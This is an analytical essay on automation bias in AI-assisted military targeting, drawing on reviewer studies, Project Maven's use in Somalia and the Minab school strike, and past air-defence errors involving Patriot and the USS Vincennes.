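Cadets are also not serving officers. They took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar to many young people. The survey could not test errors of omission, because respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice.

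It is also unclear what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped, but West Point selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians. In rounds where the advice was wrong, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would make the mistake.

The cadets' results seem hard to reconcile with Katrina Manson's account of the Army targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round to it and clicked "accept, accept, accept", but his task was different. Each cadet studied the aircraft and chose an answer before seeing any advice, and did so only ten times, whereas the targeter repeatedly saw the software's answer first. Manson does not say how many of the detections he accepted were wrong. If 99 in 100 were right, accepting most of them quickly may have been a sensible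 use of his time.

### Why better software gets less scrutiny

Reviewers learn from experience how often checking finds a mistake. If the first 200 checks find nothing wrong, the next feels like wasted effort, and a reviewer who skips it will probably see no bad result. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing failures if the system's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When supervision was their only task, they noticed failures very well in both cases.

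An army should probably give reviewers no other tasks, but that may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found the bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that took much mental effort to check. Reviewing a target is more like making a diagnosis than watching a gauge. Kahn and colleagues quote the same review as finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

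More accurate software can still be safer overall, depending on how much an army uses it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one version gets 10% of nominations wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Of 1,000 nominations a day, 100 are wrong and 20 of those get through. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 30% of the errors. At the same volume, seven errors get through, but if the headquarters processes 5,000 nominations a day, 35 do. A commander who knows only that the error rate has fallen from 10% to 1% would not expect that increase.

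*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that concentrates on health care, reports that most research finds decision-support software improves people's overall performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy in reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on difficult tasks but made no significant difference on easy ones. Not using the software would avoid automation bias but would also give up these gains.

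### Errors that a reviewer can't see

In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden in the picture. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their comparison because even careful respondents could not have checked the advice. A targeting reviewer sees some recommendations that can be checked and some that can't, and cannot tell from the screen which are which.

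The share of errors that review catches is therefore the product of two numbers:

$$\text{share caught}=v\times d$$

Here v is the share of wrong nominations that leave some visible sign in the material the reviewer has, and d is the share of those that the reviewer notices. If v is 60% and d is 80%, review catches 48% of the wrong nominations. Giving reviewers more time might raise d to 95%, but they would still catch only 57%, and even unlimited time could not raise that above 60%. A new source of information that raised v to 90% would let them catch 72% with d still at 80%. In cases like the strike on the school in Minab, where old data appears to have been at fault, a second look at the same file would probably not have helped.

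Software can also get worse without any visible change on the display. If an enemy starts painting its trucks differently, for example, the detector may miss or mislabel more of them. Tan et al. call this silent degradation, which operators must infer from a few scattered errors while they work. That would be especially difficult for reviewers who never learn which of their past approvals were wrong.

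Some direct evidence for the value of independent information comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists different combinations of AI predictions and contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, while the AI predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's conclusions and their own as independent evidence when the two overlapped, the same mistake as counting three reports based on one photograph as three sources.

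Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a person than to a person assisted by AI. For low-stakes work, a headquarters could let software count parked trucks and save analysts for cases where they have information the software lacks. This conclusion is a poor argument for letting software approve strikes alone, because the software would still lack the information that helped the people.

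People can use outside knowledge to correct a system if they are free to do so. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of staff who screened calls about children at risk. When the software showed a wrongly low score, staff often still sent the case for investigation, using their own experience and information from outside the system. Their decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the wrong ones on their screens. These staff had a caller's account, whereas a targeting analyst may have only images and files that the software has already processed.

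### Testing the reviewers

Studies of radiologists have found both too little reliance on AI and too much, so a military can't assume it knows which problem its own staff have. One way to find out is to give reviewers some recommendations that are known to be wrong. Inside Precision Medicine describes such a test, in which radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the rating was right, but in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Among radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. If the AI had usually been right, the radiologists' overall accuracy would have largely hidden this weakness.

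A targeting headquarters could test its reviewers by adding nominations for buildings it knows are clinics, while blocking any approval from reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. With 400 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 76% to 84%. Reviewing 50 at 2.9 minutes each would take less than two and a half hours. The headquarters could also test for errors of omission by deleting some correct detections and seeing whether anyone noticed.

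*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied people using software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. To the researchers' surprise, interruptions and more complex tasks did not increase automation bias, so removing distractions might help reviewers less than commanders expect.

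Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people in the 1993 experiment were better at catching failures when reliability varied. But planted errors test reviewers only on the mistakes the organisers thought to include. If those mistakes are obvious, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof listed as a target, the detection rate will overstate how well reviewers perform and be almost useless.

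Another measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse. A low rate may mean that the software makes few errors or that nobody is checking properly, so interpreting it requires an independent estimate of the software's error rate. The Israeli army's own sample suggested that about 10% of the people Lavender selected had no links to Hamas. Reviewers who caught all of these errors and refused no other names would have had an override rate of about 10%. If they had refused only 1% of the names, they could have caught at most about a tenth of the errors.

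A high override rate does not prove that review is good, because reviewers may be refusing correct nominations. To judge the quality of review, an auditor would have to investigate a random sample of both approvals and refusals. Changes in the rate can also point to problems with review. If a headquarters assigns nominations at random, and reviewers refuse 8% of them in the first hour of a shift but only 2% in the last, fatigue is a more likely cause than an improvement in the software.

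### Changing how people review

Advice changes how people look at the evidence. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a study in which doctors reading X-rays tended to test whether an AI's diagnosis was correct instead of searching for evidence themselves. David Lyell, one of the researchers who reviewed the 40 studies, told the publication that this change was a form of automation bias. A reviewer told that an object is a rocket launcher may look for a launch tube and find something that resembles one.

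Software could prevent this by hiding its label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Both aircraft surveys worked this way, which may partly explain why wrong advice changed so few answers. Wrong advice reduced the radiologists' accuracy much more, although the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison. However, reviewers who judge first may stick to a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. They also take longer, since they have to do the whole job.

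A headquarters could use the method on a random sample. If its 20 reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of 200 nominations without seeing the software's label, this would take 4,000 of their 14,400 minutes and leave about 2.2 minutes instead of 2.9 for each of the other 4,800. The headquarters would get a daily estimate of how often the software disagrees with an analyst who hasn't seen its label. Someone would still have to investigate the disagreements to find out which was right.

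The way software presents its advice also matters. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found that when people used AI to select job applicants, how thoroughly they checked its advice affected the quality of their decisions. According to BrainFacts, showing several ratings instead of one overall score helped, but reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not. The failure of the reminders is discouraging for militaries that rely on the formal responsibility of the person who approves a strike.

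Confidence scores may not help much either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Greater transparency helped them judge more accurately when to follow the advice, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Reviewers of a proposed target may therefore benefit more from seeing the images, their dates and the evidence against the label than from seeing "85% confident". A fluent summary from a language model could make checking harder if it omits those details. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

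Evidence conflicts on whether training prevents automation bias. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier research that automation bias affects novices, experts and teams, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms can make a person miss what a computer missed, and training does not address all of them. For example, a reviewer with 2.9 minutes per nomination may follow the software for lack of time, which a course on automation bias would not fix.

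The mammogram test suggests that experience reduces the problem without removing it. When the supposed AI was wrong, experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. To find out whether a training course helps, an army could give it to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then plant the same errors in everyone's work several months later. The delay matters because reviewers who have just heard a lecture on automation bias will probably watch for it, but may lose their scepticism as they use the system, as the targeter Manson described did.

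## Checking what the strikes hit: Somalia and Minab

A headquarters can test its reviewers with planted errors because it already knows the right answers, but finding out who was in a building after a real strike can take months. To learn whether AI-assisted targeting harms fewer civilians than older methods, a researcher would need a record of which strikes used AI, a count of the civilians harmed in each, and similar strikes without AI for comparison. The US military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. It publishes some counts of civilian deaths, but they tend to come late and be far lower than outside monitors' counts.

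### No record of which strikes used AI

On the night of 2 February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command (Centcom) said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

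Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says that when reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has reviewed hundreds of the military's own assessments of such cases and says those assessments have not examined the technology used to choose the target.

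Without a record of which strikes used AI, researchers can only compare periods when it was available with periods when it was not, which can hide a real effect. Suppose Maven halves civilian deaths in the strikes that use it, but only one strike in five does. Total civilian deaths would fall by about 10%, which would be hard to detect because death tolls vary so much during a war.

Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That leaves hardly any unaided strikes to compare them with when judging whether the software reduces civilian harm. The military could create a comparison for a new tool by giving it first to randomly chosen headquarters. If 20% of strikes harm civilians and the tool cuts that to 15%, a trial would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the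 improvement.

### Two very different counts

US Africa Command (Africom) has confirmed killing six Somali civilians in total. Airwars estimates that as many as 170 died in 103 incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Guardian investigation. The Guardian also found that a US attack on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. Africom reviewed the incident and decided that the evidence did not meet its "more likely than not" threshold, according to From the Trenches World Report's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*.

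That threshold explains part of the gap. If the military considered it 40% likely that it had caused each of a hundred deaths, it would add none of them to the official total. Airwars relies on reports from the area, which could describe a fighter as a civilian or miss deaths in places where the armed group al-Shabaab keeps reporters out. Airwars's minimum figures are more useful than its maximum ones for comparing periods, but they still depend on how many people were reporting.

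Official counts of civilian deaths can rise sharply when somebody investigates. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Defense Department report that accepted this toll for two strikes in Yemen in 2025. But the Pentagon now has fewer people to do this work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, according to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). If the official toll falls in the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether fewer civilians died or the deaths were not investigated.

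### A car near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected the car, which human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

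If the three men were civilians, as Barakat says, then a person wrongly judged their vehicle to be a threat in the middle of a raid. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but without that detection the car might well have driven past unnoticed. A detector with higher recall gives commanders more objects to misjudge, so better detection can increase harm if identification doesn't improve with it.

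Little about this case would have reached a researcher's dataset. The military rejected Barakat's claim, so anyone relying on the official finding would have recorded no civilian harm. It never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. For more than six years, anyone using public records would have counted this as a strike without AI.

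### Somalia before and after December 2017

Manson reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first two rows and the last row of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

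| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average toll per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

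The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. If the risk had been the same in both periods, chance alone would have produced a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

### Looser rules and more strikes

In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Amnesty International's Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. A 2019 Amnesty report concluded that the looser rules had allowed misidentifications that led to fatal attacks, according to The Intercept (2019). The report came out years before Maven's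 role in Somalia became public, so it could not have weighed Maven's effect against that of the looser rules.

The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The number of strikes was partly a political choice. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years and 219 during Trump's first four. Software might have helped find targets for some of these strikes, since finding more targets is one of Maven's purposes, but the old rules would have required commanders to refuse many of them.

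Because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Splitting it in March 2017 would give three periods and a much better test. Only the rules changed between the first and second periods, and Maven arrived between the second and third while the rules stayed loose. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, the rules would be the more likely cause. Airwars documents strikes one by one, so it could publish this comparison, although the nine-month period might contain too few strikes for a firm conclusion.

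It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in Somalia. Its first users there disconnected it, and if it stayed off for long, it could not have affected most of the 153 strikes. Manson writes that the first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

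The analysis concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and that so few strikes have a known link to AI that measuring its role is "nigh impossible". It does not claim that the software caused the deaths. The published rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes harming civilians could have come entirely from Maven, with the looser rules making no difference. The figures would be the same if the looser rules alone would have raised the share to 25% and Maven had brought it down to 20%.

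The Somali figures refute neither side, but they leave the claims of benefit without support. A Palantir spokesperson responded to the analysis by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no measurement. There is a reasonable case that AI could help. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents found 12 ways in which civilians come to harm, and that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. Outsiders don't have the Pentagon's strike records, which could show whether it has taken any of these opportunities.

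### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more.

The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry and spoke anonymously because the government has not released the findings. Satellite images confirm what they say about the site, but their account of what happened inside the military relies on their word. They may have seen only parts of the process or had reasons to stress some failures over others.

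The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and years of other online activity, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

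In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them, but entered it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. The database listed the site as an IRGC facility for another seven years.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images from 2019 should have shown the football pitch that was there in 2018. The images may have been older than reported, may have shown another part of the compound, or may have shown the school without anyone recognising it.

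Late in February, the administration ordered an overwhelming first day of strikes, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list of targets. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Preparing lists of proposed targets, including checking how they fitted the operation's aims, had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of this work now took several minutes in Maven. The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

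The cut from hours to minutes applies to preparing the list. Officers may have taken longer to approve the school, and nobody has published how long any reviewer spent on it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders usually take part in the process. Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high throughout, which suggests that these reviewers all started from the same database entry and that few, if any, looked for evidence that the entry was wrong.

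Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have done so. Their work includes mapping the schools, homes and hospitals around a target and proposing safer ways to strike it. Centcom's civilian-harm team did not review the Minab site. The team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake. It seems fairly likely, since anyone searching for schools near the base could have found this one online, but one person could not have done that search for around 1,000 targets in a few days.

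Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why staff expected this. This looks like automation bias. If a system never checks the age of its data, the lack of a warning doesn't show that the data is current, but users see the same screen as they would if the system had checked and found no problem.

### What the inquiries have produced

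A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In March, Centcom appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said on 19 May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven played in selecting the site. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the continuing investigation.

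Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise. Palantir may therefore have described its obligations correctly but left out a danger it could have reduced, for example by displaying the age of the evidence beside each target.

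After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well they work also requires knowing how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. An obvious test would be to run them on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February. They might fail if the analyst's note is still in a separate system and they cannot detect a playground in a recent image.

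In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had breached its legal duty to take every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in both Minab and Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The mission's finding on verification applies whether or not AI was involved, because the duty to check a target is the same whether people or software produced the target list.

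### Software, old data or haste

Many accounts treat AI as a cause of the strike. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, stated in March, six months before Bloomberg described the inquiry's findings, that Maven's recommendations had contributed. Later evidence partly supports this, since Maven did recommend the school as a target. But there is no sign that an algorithm mistook the school for a barracks. People had classified the site years earlier, and a planner working by hand from the same database would probably also have ranked an IRGC naval facility near the top.

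The same kind of error occurred in May 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. He said the databases planners used as a safeguard still listed the embassy at its previous address, which it had left about three years earlier. As in Minab, checking the target against existing records could not show that the records were wrong.

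Old data alone can't explain the timing of the strike, because the wrong entry had been in the database for years without causing any deaths. It became dangerous when commanders wanted more than 1,000 targets for one day and had the software to assemble them. The US could have taken another week, and Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when targets are planned in advance, particularly when a country chooses when to start the war.

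Speed is therefore the most plausible link between a familiar kind of error and this strike, but this is still an inference. No one had corrected the entry in seven years without a deadline, and an extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to order a new image, search for the school or find the 2019 note. Maven probably mattered most because it let a hurried staff handle so many targets and led some of them to believe, wrongly, that it was checking the data. This could be checked against the system's logs, if they show who opened the Minab file, for how long, how old its newest image was and whether Maven moved the site up the list.

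## Letting a system respond without waiting for a person

The US chose when to attack Iran, so it could have delayed the strike on Minab to check its target list. A ship's crew with a missile coming towards them has no such choice, and may not have time for any decision at all. An automatic response is easiest to defend in a case like that. Three questions largely decide whether one is justified:

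- How long is there to act? If a person has time to check the threat, there is little reason to skip the check.
- What does a wrong response cost? An interceptor wasted on a decoy costs money, while one that hits an airliner kills everyone aboard.
- Can anyone undo it? Staff can reconnect a computer that software cut off by mistake, but nobody can bring back an aircraft.

Holding fire can also be the wrong response. Let p be the chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile, M the number of people who die if it is and the defenders hold fire, and W the number who die if they shoot down a harmless one. If a shot always works, firing costs fewer lives on average when:

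$$p > \frac{W}{M+W}$$

In May 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark. If a similar attack would kill 37 people, a crew trying to minimize expected deaths should fire on what might be a friendly two-seat jet when the chance of an attack is above about 5%. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 89%. A firing rule that is reasonable where there are no airliners can therefore be reckless under an air route.

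### Twelve seconds for each missile

Suppose a missile flies for 240 seconds. Radar detects it 60 seconds after launch, and the defenders must engage it at least 60 seconds before impact:

$$240-60-60=120\ \text{seconds}$$

In those two minutes, somebody has to work out what the object is, rule out a friendly aircraft, get any approval they need and fire. If ten missiles arrive at once, a single operator has 12 seconds for each.

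One phone call to headquarters could use up all 12 seconds an operator has for each missile. A second operator would double the time to 24 seconds, provided the two work on different missiles. Placing a radar further forward to detect the missiles 30 seconds earlier would add only three seconds per missile. When so many missiles arrive together, a person who approves each shot is probably just confirming what the screen shows. The useful human decision comes earlier, when a commander decides which kinds of object the system may fire at, where and for how long.

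When only one missile is in the air, the operator can spend the full two minutes on it, which is enough time for a real check. A battery could therefore have good reason to use an automatic mode during a mass attack but little reason to use it against a single missile an hour later.

US policy allows for these cases. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from an extra review by senior officials. To qualify, a weapon must defend a crewed base or vessel against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and must select objects, not people, as targets. A typical example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can automatically find, track and fire at incoming missiles. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile about a mile away, a distance that a missile near the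 speed of sound covers in about five seconds. Few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship at a missile's height and speed, so mistakes are unlikely, but they do happen. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American plane that was towing its practice target, and both crew members ejected.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar detects objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

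*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which the semi-automatic and automatic modes would be adjacent. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. The modes differ most when the operator is confused or distracted and does nothing. The system may then let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, or shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

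In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had very little time to act and a miss could let a nuclear warhead through, but there was almost nothing friendly at that altitude to hit. Patriot can face similar time pressure, but its missiles fly through lower air, which friendly pilots also use and where objects are harder to tell apart. A wrong shot is therefore far more likely and would kill people on the defenders' own side.

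When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. Iraq's Scud missiles changed that in 1991, because a person could not work through the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile in time. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army emerged from the war confident in the system. According to Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, the Army then reduced crews' training and experience despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

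### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be heading straight for the battery.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented this. A radar sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, and a British military inquiry concluded that it had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for one IFF mode and some of its communications equipment, so it had little information from other radars. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have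 reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

The same inquiry criticised the classification rules for being based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. Broader rules identify more real missiles but also misclassify more friendly jets as missiles.

Commanders responded by adding a human check: they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor looked for the missile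 with its own seeker and found the aircraft instead.

People had regained only limited control. The officer could prevent a launch by leaving the launchers on standby, but ordering them off standby was, in effect, an order to fire. Hawley says the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A safer control would have separated readying a launcher from firing it.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Even that low rate produced a high share of mistaken engagements because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, which is the base-rate problem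 again.

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training concentrated on drills, which a crew could perform perfectly without ever having to question what the system displayed. The Army's own inquiry said Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

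The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. It found that the IFF system had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that Patriot batteries shared too little information with other air-defence units. It also said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face in 2003. Hawley quotes its recommendations that the Army move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and train crews on confusing situations that include surprises.

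More human control also carried risks. After the second loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which he attributes to luck.

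The Army has since taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He says he warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that one of the Army's investigators later told him he had predicted everything that went wrong, though he is not a neutral judge of his own paper. Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because an operator who intervenes too much could let some through. He objects to putting an operator in front of a screen, calling this human control, and expecting that person to stay alert for hours and then correct the machine within a minute. Laboratory research on automation bias supports his doubts.

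### What the Vincennes crew had on their screens

People made every important decision aboard the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's account with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computer and missile system.

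| | Aegis tapes at launch | The ship's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code did appear once on one operator's console. Senior officers who reviewed the case could not confirm its source, but thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas might have sent it. An operator had to manually move the area from which the console was requesting codes. If that area stayed over the airfield after the airliner left, the console could have picked up a different plane's code. The code never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system never recorded it, but the crew had by then labelled the airliner an F-14.

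Nobody has fully explained the error about altitude. The sailor who reported that the plane was descending had a display in front of him that would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that, once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, stress led him to reject information that didn't fit that belief. The officer advising the captain on air threats repeated the report without checking his own display, which would have taken a few seconds. Another officer jumped up and said that the plane might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the comment.

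Kahn and colleagues go too far in describing Aegis as having correctly identified the plane as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The crew misread accurate data on height and speed, but Aegis had given them no identification to reject.

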